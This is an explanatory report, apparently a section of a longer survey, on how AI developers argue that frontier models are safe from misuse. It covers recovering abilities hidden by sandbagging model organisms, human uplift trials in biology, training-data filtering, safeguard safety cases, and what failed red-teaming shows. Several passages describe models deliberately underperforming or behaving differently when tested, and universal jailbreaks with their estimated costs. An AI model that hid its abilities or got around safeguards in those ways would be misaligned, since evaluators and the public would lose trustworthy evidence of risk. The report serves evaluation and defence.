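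Recovering the hidden ability was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Some honest models also improved, so a higher score did not show which models had been sandbagging. This hardly matters for an inability argument, because the developer needs the highest score the model can reach, whatever caused the rise.

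But the correct answer had to come from the test itself. Training the models on other tasks did not work, and neither did training them only to stop refusing. Testers who want this assurance about a dangerous task therefore need someone who can already do it.

Two papers from August 2026 recovered hidden abilities by intervening in the models' internal computations. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* reports full recovery of abilities hidden by two kinds of password lock in three models, even with the wrong password. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* covers five kinds of test model and finds a limit in one that had an extra defense on top of the lock. Grafting needed about 40 pairs of runs, each pairing a run in which the model was honest with one in which it underperformed. Testers of an ordinary new model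 have no such pairs because they do not know when it is being honest.

Researchers had trained or instructed all of these models to hide their abilities. Taylor and colleagues warn that password locks may be easier to undo than sandbagging a model develops on its own. The experiments give good reason to trust a low score when testers have trained the model on correct solutions to the same task, and much less reason when they have only prompted it.

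### Measuring what the model adds for people

Leading models score high on virology questions, which weakens any argument from written tests that they lack the capability. A developer can still argue that novices could not turn good answers into a weapon. A researcher at the testing organization METR (2026) wrote that in early 2025 it was unclear how much the models' success on benchmarks would help a beginner in a real laboratory.

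Red teams rarely test whether a user could act on a model's harmful content, or could have found it with a search engine. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-team exercises end as soon as the content appears.

A human uplift study compares people who have the model with similar people who have only ordinary tools. Vaccaro and colleagues express the result as a ratio, U = performance with the model ÷ performance without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift. If people with the model can do the task and nobody in the comparison group can, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as the most serious warning. They also want the model tested alone, to show whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on its answers.

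*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured the capability and not the safeguards.

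Four people with the models (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The group with the models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. In an analysis of the pooled data, the models multiplied success on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

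That interval is more informative than the lack of a significant difference, which may mean only that too few people succeeded. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers name in advance the smallest uplift that would be dangerous, then test whether the real effect is below it. The trial is reassuring if that threshold is a fivefold gain, their example, but inconclusive if it is a doubling. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an uplift of 2.53 from Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, which contributed to the company's stricter protections for that model. Anthropic's participants worked on how to acquire a biological weapon, not in a laboratory, so the two trials' ratios are not directly comparable. But Hong and colleagues could not rule out an effect as large as the one Anthropic found.

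Practical skill appears to have been a smaller obstacle in the trial than it first seemed. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials for one of the harder tasks as having asked for the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. If all 12 successes came from those 29, then 41 percent of the people using the right materials and method succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and the 2026 models that the researchers tried no longer made several of the same mistakes, so the null result is weak evidence about current models.

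In 2025, models already helped novices a lot on tasks that need only a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without models on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. This shows that the knowledge part of making a weapon has become much easier. It does not prove that a novice could make one, because that also takes laboratory work.

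### Removing the knowledge from the training data

Developers can also try to ensure that a model lacks a dangerous capability by filtering dangerous material out of its training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, small by current standards, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Their stronger filter removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training stage. The models trained on filtered text did much worse than the others on questions about the removed subject and about as well on everything else.

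Researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments). Earlier defenses, added after a model had learned the material, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the ten thousand steps needed to undo the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text, and some attackers would lack the skill to train a model. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict the properties of proteins. Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins more in larger models, up to 3 billion parameters,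 and left performance on other proteins mostly intact. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size but was only about $80 for the largest model.

An API blocks this route unless the developer lets customers fine-tune the model. Users can still supply the missing knowledge as documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for instance after a search tool had retrieved it. Filtering is therefore most useful against a novice who would not know which papers to provide. It gives less protection against an expert, or when the model can search the web and find the papers itself. If the developer blocks such documents, it is relying on a safeguard again.

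Filtering also takes knowledge away from legitimate researchers. Maiwald and colleagues describe a newer approach that concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training, so the developer can remove that part afterward. The developer could then offer the reduced model to the public and the full one to trusted users.

### Where the argument still holds

Developers of leading models can now rarely argue that their models lack dangerous capabilities, as Buhl and colleagues expected. In biology, SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on a virology test where experts score 21.6 percent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI agents have beaten the median expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. Developers can still point to the difficulty of physical work, but the best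 evidence for that comes from models more than a year old.

Tests in cybersecurity can closely resemble the real harm, because testers can let a model attack real software under controlled conditions. Once GPT-6 Astra had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, OpenAI could no longer argue that the model lacked the ability. Filtering is also less promising in cybersecurity than in biology, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same knowledge as finding one to repair.

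Developers can still argue that weaker models lack the capability, and they can argue this for leading models when the claim is narrow enough. The companies made such a narrow claim in 2025, when they said their models would not substantially help states make biological weapons. An inability argument matters most to developers that publish their models' weights, because they cannot rely on safeguards that a user can remove.

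Reflection AI made a related argument for Beam, an open-weight model it introduced in November. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-person trial that found no statistically significant difference between Beam and a rival model, Kimi K3. The company concluded that Beam gives novices no material uplift. Even a perfect tie would show only that Beam adds nothing to what Kimi K3 already offers, and Beam could still have the capability. A trial that small could also miss a large difference. If ten people used each model and one succeeded with Kimi K3, seven would have to succeed with Beam for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

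## The safety case for safeguards, premise by premise

A developer that can no longer argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. The fullest published example of that argument is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., May 2025). It describes a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could meaningfully help a novice cause large-scale harm if it answered every request.

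The company tries to show that the assistant, with its safeguards in place, adds no more than a threshold T of expected harm. Expected harm is the average damage per year, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. An attack that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year and would kill 10,000 people counts as ten expected deaths a year.

This claim is weaker than "users cannot elicit the capability". The company could defend it while knowing that some people get past its safeguards, as long as few of them go on to cause harm they could not have caused otherwise. The claim combines weaker forms of two earlier claims, that users reach the capability rarely enough and that reaching it adds nothing to what they could do anyway.

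Clymer and colleagues chose this claim because red-team results alone are hard to turn into a decision. If a tester needs 40 hours to find a jailbreak, the company still doesn't know whether the assistant is safe to release. Several of the team work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that developers need a measure of how well safeguards work and a threshold on that measure for each level of risk. To apply a limit on added harm, the company must also estimate what attackers could do without the assistant. Vaccaro and colleagues found that most red-team reports lack this comparison. A stricter claim would have been hard to defend, since US and UK government testers had found existing models highly vulnerable to jailbreaks.

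The paper gives no value for T. The company has to derive one from its own safety policy by converting descriptive levels such as "high" risk into numbers. The company then tries to reduce the protected assistant's risk to that of a less capable model that has no safeguards.

### Measuring the time that safeguards cost

The hypothetical company trains its assistant to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers on every request and answer. Users have to prove their identity. The company suspends and eventually bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, pays people who report jailbreaks, and updates the assistant and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks.

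To test the safeguards, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of a harmful project, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The staff who build the safeguards do not see the set, so they cannot tune the safeguards to those requests. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to fulfill the requests, in any order and any wording. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected assistant would give.

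Each red-teamer's results form a safeguard evasion curve, which shows how many of their requests the model had fulfilled after each hour they spent trying to get past the safeguards. The shape of the curve matters as well as its end point. Suppose two red-teamers both get 50 requests fulfilled in 100 hours. The first needs two hours for each request, while the second gets none fulfilled for 95 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and gets all 50 fulfilled in the last five. If the second red-teamer's method became public, other users could skip the 95 hours, while the first red-teamer's work would save them much less.

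The company tests account bans separately and bans nobody in the main evaluation. Red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary more by chance. Instead, the company tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and, for each ban, adds the time needed to get a new account to their recorded time. A separate red team estimates this by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that a red team cannot use. If a new account took 20 hours to get and a red-teamer would have lost three accounts, the company would add 60 hours to that person's recorded time.

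Daily updates also complicate the test, because a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the next update. The safety case assumes that a real novice could use only about three answers a day, and so would lose the jailbreak after a few of them. To match this, the test runs an update after every three fulfilled requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner. If real attackers can collect answers quickly and use them later, the test makes the safeguards look better than they are.

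Finally, the company combines the curves and extends them into a smooth trend. For any number of requests, the trend gives a range for how long an attacker might need to get them all past the safeguards.

### From lost time to added harm

Clymer and colleagues turn this lost time into expected harm with what they call an uplift model. It compares the risk with the protected assistant to the risk with no assistant at all. The expected harm per year in either case is

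R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage if an attempt succeeds. The time-cost curve, p(t), gives the chance that somebody who works on an attempt for time t will succeed. The willingness-to-pay distribution, f(t), describes how long attackers are prepared to work before they give up. The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries. The uplift is the difference between the two risks:

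U = R(protected assistant) − R(no assistant)

The published formula for the risk with no assistant uses the time-cost curve for the unprotected assistant. This is evidently a mistake, because the paper defines a separate curve for attackers who have no assistant.

Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, how long attackers persist and how likely they are to succeed without the assistant. Tests of the unprotected assistant help them estimate how much faster it makes the work. The evasion curves then supply the link to the protected assistant:

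p(protected)(r/Q + E(r)) = p(unprotected)(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of requests an attacker has made, Q is the number the attacker would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. For example, an attacker who makes three requests a day without safeguards needs 30 days to make 90 requests. If the safeguards add 60 days, the attacker is as likely to have succeeded after 90 days as someone with the unprotected assistant would be after 30.

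Under this equation, safeguards reduce harm only because some attackers quit before they succeed. An extra 60 days would stop most attackers if most of them quit within two months, but very few if the dangerous ones are ready to work for years. The estimate of how long attackers persist is therefore as important as anything the red team measures.

Taken literally, the equation can also make an assistant with strong safeguards look safer than no assistant, because it assumes that attackers keep making the same requests however long each one takes. A sensible attacker would turn to ordinary tools instead. A company using the equation should therefore not let the estimated success rate with the protected assistant fall below the rate without it.

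An example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year. The table gives the chance that one attempt succeeds in four situations.

| Situation | Success rate per attempt | Expected successes per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.1 | none |
| Unprotected assistant | 1% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Protected assistant, as estimated | 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
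| Protected assistant, if safeguards cost attackers half the estimated time | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the red-team estimate is right, the safeguards remove eight ninths of the added risk. If they add only half as much time to an attack as estimated, and this raises the success rate to 0.5 percent, the added risk is four times what the company thought. If each success killed 1,000 people on average, the assistant would add 400 expected deaths a year instead of 100. A company with a threshold of 200 would have released an assistant it should have held back.

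The success rate rose by a factor of only 2.5, but the added risk rose more because the company subtracts the same 0.1 successes in both cases. This subtraction also makes the result sensitive to errors in the starting risk. If the true success rate without the assistant were 0.15 percent, the protected assistant would add only 0.05 successes a year, half the original estimate. An expert who overstates every risk to be careful could therefore understate the uplift. The cautious choice is a low estimate of what attackers can do without the assistant and a high estimate of what they can do with it.

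### The attackers and routes outside the model

The calculation supports the company's claim only together with several premises. The main ones, with the paper's labels, are:

- C1: The assistant could push risk above T only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- C2.1: The company will correct a deployment within one month of finding that the risk is too high.
- C2.2: The evaluations give a cautious upper limit on the risk over the coming month.
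- C2.3: That upper limit is now below T.
- C3: The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

A novice here is someone working alone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. C1 therefore rules out substantial added harm from everyone else, including experts, organized groups and states. This is in effect an inability argument, and Clymer and colleagues list experts' assessment of capability tests as the evidence for it. Weaknesses in those tests therefore also weaken the safeguard argument, even if the safeguards work perfectly against novices.

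The strongest objection to C1 is that a model good enough to need safeguards may also help people who already have some of the skills. The officials who suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 worried about foreign military intelligence services, which have experts and far more than $30,000. A company can reply by writing a separate argument for each kind of attacker, using a red team that matches the attacker's skill and money. That may be practical for a small group of trained biologists, but it is much harder for a state, because few companies could assemble a red team as capable as a state's own staff.

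The company may also have missed a route to harm. *Safety Cases* warned in 2024 that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy open to users. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that developers add explicit "completeness claims" wherever an argument depends on having found all the relevant cases. C1 is such a claim, and stating it lets reviewers challenge it but does not make it true.

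The longer version of C1 also has a logical gap, because it requires only that no other route could push risk above T. If the main route adds slightly less than T and the others together add nearly as much, the total is almost 2T even though every premise is true. The premise is stronger in the paper's summary, where the assistant must pose no risk in that class except through the chosen route. This version closes the gap but is harder to prove.

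C1 is especially hard to defend for computer attacks because they can take many routes. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing an attack that is unusually easy or unusually close to legitimate work. If users cannot get the assistant to help with that attack, they probably cannot get it to help with harder or more obvious ones. The company would still need evidence that the safeguards are weakest on the attack it chose.

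### Whether the evaluation is cautious enough

The argument depends mostly on C2.2, which in turn depends on several smaller premises. One is that the set of harmful requests represents what attackers would ask for. If the experts leave out a stage at which the assistant is helpful and the safeguards are weak, the evasion curves will make evasion look harder than it is. The test rules partly address this problem. Red-teamers may use any wording and combine parts of several answers, so a harmless-looking way to get the same information still counts against the safeguards. But they have no reason to look for information that no request in the set asks for.

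Counting requests is also a poor measure of help when a model can carry out an attack given only the goal, because a single request could then replace weeks of questions. The uplift model assumes a fixed number of requests per day and no benefit from more, which suits a model that answers one question at a time. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is difficult to make for threats that need only a few requests.

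The inputs from experts are a more serious weakness. The paper's outline lists only "Expert assessment" as evidence for the uplift model's assumptions and estimates. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) shows how uncertain real estimates can be. Righetti considered a future AI that would enable another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would help them plan an attack. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, but the 90 percent range for the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000.

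Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed these estimates. They typically estimated a rise from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths, with a similarly wide range. If a company had set T at 10,000 added deaths a year, the unprotected model would exceed the limit under Righetti's central estimate but not under the reviewers'. This disagreement would stop mattering only if safeguards reduced the risk a great deal.

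Righetti's model also shows a gap in the one by Clymer and colleagues, who assume that the number of attempts stays the same whether or not the assistant exists. Righetti assumes that AI doubles the share of people without a laboratory biology doctorate who would try to make a virus in a given year. People may try something because it now looks possible. In the invented example above, suppose that the protected assistant doubled the attempts from 100 to 200 while the success rate stayed at 0.2 percent. Expected successes would be 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the assistant would add 0.3 instead of 0.1, tripling the added risk even though the safeguards performed exactly as tested.

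More recent work still lacks measured inputs. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar calculation to compare companies' safety thresholds. They estimate that AI adds about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks when the most advanced models are available through a public API. To model the effect of tighter access, they use multipliers they chose themselves, without measured data. They write that a real audit would need figures such as how often identity checks wrongly accept someone and how often jailbreaks succeed, some of which may not be public.

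For biology, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support a numerical estimate. Experts at a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) gave some of the reasons. Biological data are uncertain, conditions vary from place to place, and much laboratory skill is hard to write down, so it is difficult to establish how well people do without AI, which is the baseline the uplift model needs.

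A company can respond by choosing cautious values throughout, and Clymer and colleagues say that every assumption in their model, even a false one, can be made cautious. But they warn against "crying wolf". If every estimate is pessimistic, the model may rule out assistants that would be safe, and managers may stop taking it seriously. A better use of the model is to vary each uncertain input and see which ones change the decision. The company has a fairly strong argument if the assistant stays below T even when attackers persist for twice as long and make twice as many attempts, but not if a small change in one guess reverses the result.

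Another premise is that the assistant behaves the same way in the evaluation as it will after release. If it refused more often because it recognized a test, the safeguards would look stronger than they are. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues thought such a difference in behavior was unlikely. They argued that conditions in the evaluation differ little from those after release, that a model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm, and that models did not seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to get through safety testing.

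The argument about ability gets weaker as models improve, and the sandbagging experiments described earlier showed that testers struggle to tell when a model is hiding something. The separate classifiers reduce the danger because they can block a harmful answer even when the assistant would give it.

The upper limit must also cover a sudden failure of the safeguards, as when somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that successful jailbreaks need not make a model's answers worse, and they advise developers not to count on worse answers as a safety margin.

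### One month to correct a deployment

A test before release cannot settle the matter, because many more people will look for jailbreaks afterward. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the company follow three policies:

1. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T.
2. It keeps testing the safeguards after release and lets red-teamers search the internet and buy jailbreaks, as attackers could.
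3. If the estimates show that the risk is going to cross T, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before that happens.

The company allows itself one month to make the correction. The paper checks whether a month is short enough by simulating a deployment many times. In the simulation, novices begin attempts at random dates, and at some point a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. The risk then rises gradually, because a novice still needs a long time to finish a project. With the paper's example inputs, the risk exceeded T three months after the jailbreak. A company that noticed the jailbreak immediately and needed a month to respond would have two months to spare.

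The strongest objection to C2.1 is that some harms happen faster. A user who needs one working program for a cyberattack may need the jailbreak for only an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues concede that a company probably could not respond to such threats in time, and they leave the problem to future work. Their argument therefore suits slow biological projects much better than it suits many cyberattacks.

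The month also begins only when the company learns of the jailbreak. If attackers keep a jailbreak secret for ten weeks, a response that takes another month comes too late, even under the favorable three-month estimate. That estimate assumes the jailbreak attracts no additional attackers.

A smaller problem is that the promise is worded in two ways. In the summary, the company acts when risk is "increasing towards the threshold" and keeps it from getting there. The argument depends on this version. In the full outline, the month starts when the company finds that risk is already above T, so the company could keep its promise even if risk stayed above the threshold for a month.

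Experience suggests that companies can respond within a month once they know of a jailbreak. Anthropic's filter updates have often taken ten days or less, and its shutdown of Fable 5 was faster, though the government forced it. A company that isn't forced would have to choose to withdraw a profitable product because of an uncertain estimate. Its promise to do so is more credible if it has said in advance what result would make it act.

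C2.3, that the upper limit is now below T, follows from the numbers if the other premises hold. But the company both produces the estimate and chooses T, and if it sets T after seeing the estimate, the comparison means little. Anterola and colleagues criticize companies for setting thresholds ad hoc and propose a common minimum standard that outsiders could audit. Even with a fixed standard, the result may be close. In their cyber calculation, the estimated harm from access limited to trusted users is below a $1 billion benchmark when they use the central estimate of global cybercrime losses, but within a factor of two of it when they use an estimate near the high end.

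For C3, the paper cites the company's own policies and the judgment that no outsider seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. That judgment depends on how well the company protects the weights. The company may also loosen the safeguards itself when they block too many legitimate requests, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier. The assistant may still be safe after such a change, but evidence about the old safeguard does not automatically apply to the new one. The full outline allows only for safeguards that stay in place or improve, so the company would have to retest a looser classifier before calling it an improvement.

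### The UK principles and Google DeepMind's outline

Clymer and colleagues built their example on the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025. The principles describe five steps for a developer:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably with the threat actors and assumptions in view.
2. List the safeguards, including those that limit what users can get, those that keep attackers from getting access, and those that keep the protection effective over time.
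3. Collect evidence that the safeguards work, and have outsiders either produce or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments after release.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and let outsiders criticize the explanation.

The steps specify what a developer should document but not how much protection is enough. The institute's sample requirement is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. Under a strict reading, one successful attack would mean that the developer had failed. Clymer and colleagues replace this requirement with a limit on added harm, which the developer can meet even if some attacks succeed. However, showing that added harm stays within the limit takes a long chain of estimates that the original requirement does not need.

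The principles put more emphasis on outside review than the example safety case does, where the company could satisfy several of the weakest premises with the opinion of experts it had picked. Under the AI Security Institute's approach, the company would show its reasoning to third parties and perhaps publish a redacted version. Outside reviewers would not know the true number of attempts either, but they would have less reason to prefer a guess that permits release.

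Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a company try to misuse its own protected model, without doing real harm. If the company fails, outsiders should fail too. The paper calls this reasoning naive, because a determined attacker may put in much more effort than the company did. To compensate, it suggests giving the red team an advantage, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version with looser settings.

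Shah and colleagues also want red-teamers to attack the safety case itself. The red team picks an assumption the argument depends on, for example that the classifiers detect questions about a particular stage of weapon-making, and looks for cases in which it is false. The company then decides whether the argument still holds or the safeguards need more work. This method would improve the example by Clymer and colleagues, in which red-teamers try to get a fixed set of requests fulfilled. A team with a broader task could look for a route to harm that the experts had missed, or for a project that needs only a few answers.

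The DeepMind paper acknowledges that it lacks a good way to get from such tests to a decision about release. It says that red-teaming can show how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to the overall risk needs more research. The following month, Clymer and colleagues proposed a way to relate the two. Their method still depends on how many people will try and how long they will persist, and red-teaming cannot measure either.

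## What it shows when red teams find no way through

Developers often defend their safeguards by citing failed attacks. They let skilled people attack the model, nobody finds a universal jailbreak, and they infer that attackers won't find one either. This inference holds only if the red team searched at least as well as attackers will. A tester who works through a fixed list of prompts and gets only refusals has shown only that those prompts don't work, and an attacker who writes new ones may still succeed.

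### How a search can fall short

A red team may find nothing because it lacks skill. The AI security company Gray Swan runs public prize contests in which people try to get harmful behavior out of unnamed models. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people took part in the contest of November 16 to 27, 2026. They made 5.7 million attempts and broke the models 157,308 times, but only 1,179 of them succeeded at all. A developer who had picked one participant at random as its only tester would have had about a three-in-four chance of seeing no breaks, even though the models could be broken.

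Testers also stop when the work no longer pays, while someone who wants to use a jailbreak may keep going long after that. A person who finds a jailbreak may also have more to gain from it than the bounty. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, compares jailbreaks of the best-defended models to zero-days, the unknown software flaws that hackers keep secret or sell.

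A failed search for jailbreaks is more convincing when the testers know more about the safeguards than a customer would, because they know where to look. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's tests and protections. According to a summary by the security vendor Penligent, the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours. The institute had extensive grey-box access, so it knew more about the safeguards than an ordinary user, who might need much longer to find a jailbreak.

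Whether a red team finds a way through can depend on whether it is free to adapt its attacks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covers four families of automated attack on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed methods of disguising a request almost always failed. Most of the successes came from programs that adjusted the attack over repeated attempts, so a red team limited to fixed attacks would have missed most of the weaknesses.

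The form of access and the harmful goals a red team tests limit what it can conclude from finding no way through. A team that tests only single chat answers learns little about a model that works through a long task with tools. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that experts at the UK institute needed about five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse but ten minutes to break those against other harmful content. A team that tried only biology requests would have missed the safeguards that were easier to break.

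Graders need to judge partial successes honestly. OpenAI trains its models to answer the harmless part of a dangerous request, so an answer can begin agreeably but contain nothing useful to an attacker. A careless grader would count it as a jailbreak. A grader who insists on a complete answer may dismiss one that gives most of the steps. Developers and testers also disagree about what is serious. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that one developer had called a universal jailbreak outside its plans, while another treated the same kind of output as an emergency.

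### Effort is not coverage

Hours and prompt counts measure a red team's effort, not the share of possible attacks it tried, because a large search can keep returning to the same few ideas. Ten people who read the same forums, for example, may spend a thousand hours on variants of one method. OpenAI reported more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and the UK institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in that model in every round.

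A red team can try many attacks and still cover only a small share of the possible ones. Timm and colleagues built FAR.AI's test from 67 techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,500 combinations, or about one in 67,000. The program chose 1,000 of these at random, so those results give a fair estimate of what share of all the combinations works, but they provide no evidence about methods outside the 67 techniques. Most human red teams cannot make even this limited estimate, because they do not sample at random from a known set of attacks.

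A team that has found some flaws can estimate how many of its next finds will be new. The method, Good–Turing estimation, is named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It relies on flaws that have turned up exactly once. If nearly every new report describes a flaw that several people have already reported, the testers have probably found most of what people like them will find. If many flaws have only one report each, others are probably still waiting. The estimate is

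chance that the next report describes a new flaw ≈ number of flaws reported once ÷ total number of reports

Suppose a bounty program has received 60 valid reports of 25 distinct flaws, 15 of which have been reported only once. The estimated chance that the next report describes a new flaw is 15/60, or about one in four, so the developer has much more to find. If only one flaw had been reported just once, the estimate would fall to 1/60.

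The rules of a bounty program can bias this calculation. If the developer pays only the first person to report a flaw, later finders have little reason to send duplicates. Fixing each flaw immediately has the same effect, since nobody can find it again. Most flaws are then reported only once, which makes the estimate too high. The estimate can also be too low for attackers who think differently from the testers, because it doesn't count flaws that no tester would look for. It also doesn't measure severity, so the one new report in sixty could describe the most serious flaw.

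When testers have found no universal jailbreaks, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so it provides no estimate. The developer could apply the method to narrow jailbreaks instead, but that would only show whether testers were running out of narrow ones. For universal jailbreaks, the developer needs a different calculation, which uses the number of failed attacks to set an upper limit on how often attacks succeed. FAR.AI's bound of about $14,000 comes from a calculation of this kind.

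### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 29, 2026) reports that FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models under what it called identical conditions. FAR.AI put the price of breaking Grok 4.5 at $58 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at $278, but it failed to break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It said an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either of those two, if one existed.

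Timm and colleagues describe a test with three stages. Each combination of techniques was first tried on eight harmful requests in each of five domains. Combinations that succeeded on at least half of a domain's requests were then tried on 24 different requests, and those that again succeeded on half were tried on the full set of 72. FAR.AI applied its 75 percent bar for a universal jailbreak at this last stage. Conditions differed slightly between models. In the first stage, for example, Fable 5 and Sol ran with less reasoning before each answer than the other two. Less reasoning usually makes a model easier to jailbreak, so this difference cannot explain why these two did better.

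The tools' successes against Grok and Gemini make their failures against Fable 5 and Sol more informative. If the tools had broken none of the four models, they might have been bad tools. Because they broke two, the failures show that the other two are better protected against at least this kind of attack. A developer could check any red team in a similar way by including an older model with known weaknesses and seeing whether the team finds them.

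The grading, however, probably missed some universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI used an AI model to judge the answers, then compared its verdicts on 600 of them with human labels. The automated grading missed 23.6 percent of the true successes and wrongly counted 2.3 percent of the failures as successes. If it missed successes evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to reach the 75 percent bar. FAR.AI acknowledges that more jailbreaks may exist but says the ranking of the models stands.

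In biology, it missed 20 of 60 true successes, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67 percent on average. The misses cannot have been spread evenly across jailbreaks, because the test found ten universal biological jailbreaks in an older model, Grok 4.3. But its failure to find any in Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro is still weaker evidence than it looks.

FAR.AI also estimated costs for an attacker who tries random combinations one at a time. This attacker tests each one on eight requests, spends about a hundred requests on any that look promising, and stops at the first universal jailbreak.

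| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |

In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a Grok jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none of the jailbreaks found for Grok 4.5 was universal in biology. The announcement overstated these results by describing the $58 attack as working in every domain.

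FAR.AI calculated each figure in the table by multiplying the cost of testing one combination by the number an attacker would have to try, with an adjustment for near-duplicates. When no combination worked, it could only set a minimum for that number. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the statistical rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that no more than about 3 in 1,000 of all combinations work. An attacker would then need at least 333 attempts on average, and multiplying that by the cost of each attempt gives the lower bound in dollars.

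The bound applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If exactly 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, about a quarter of attackers would find one within their first 100 attempts, for less than a third of the average cost. The bound is also rough. The formula includes each model's price per request, so the result should vary between models, but the table gives $14,200 for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak.

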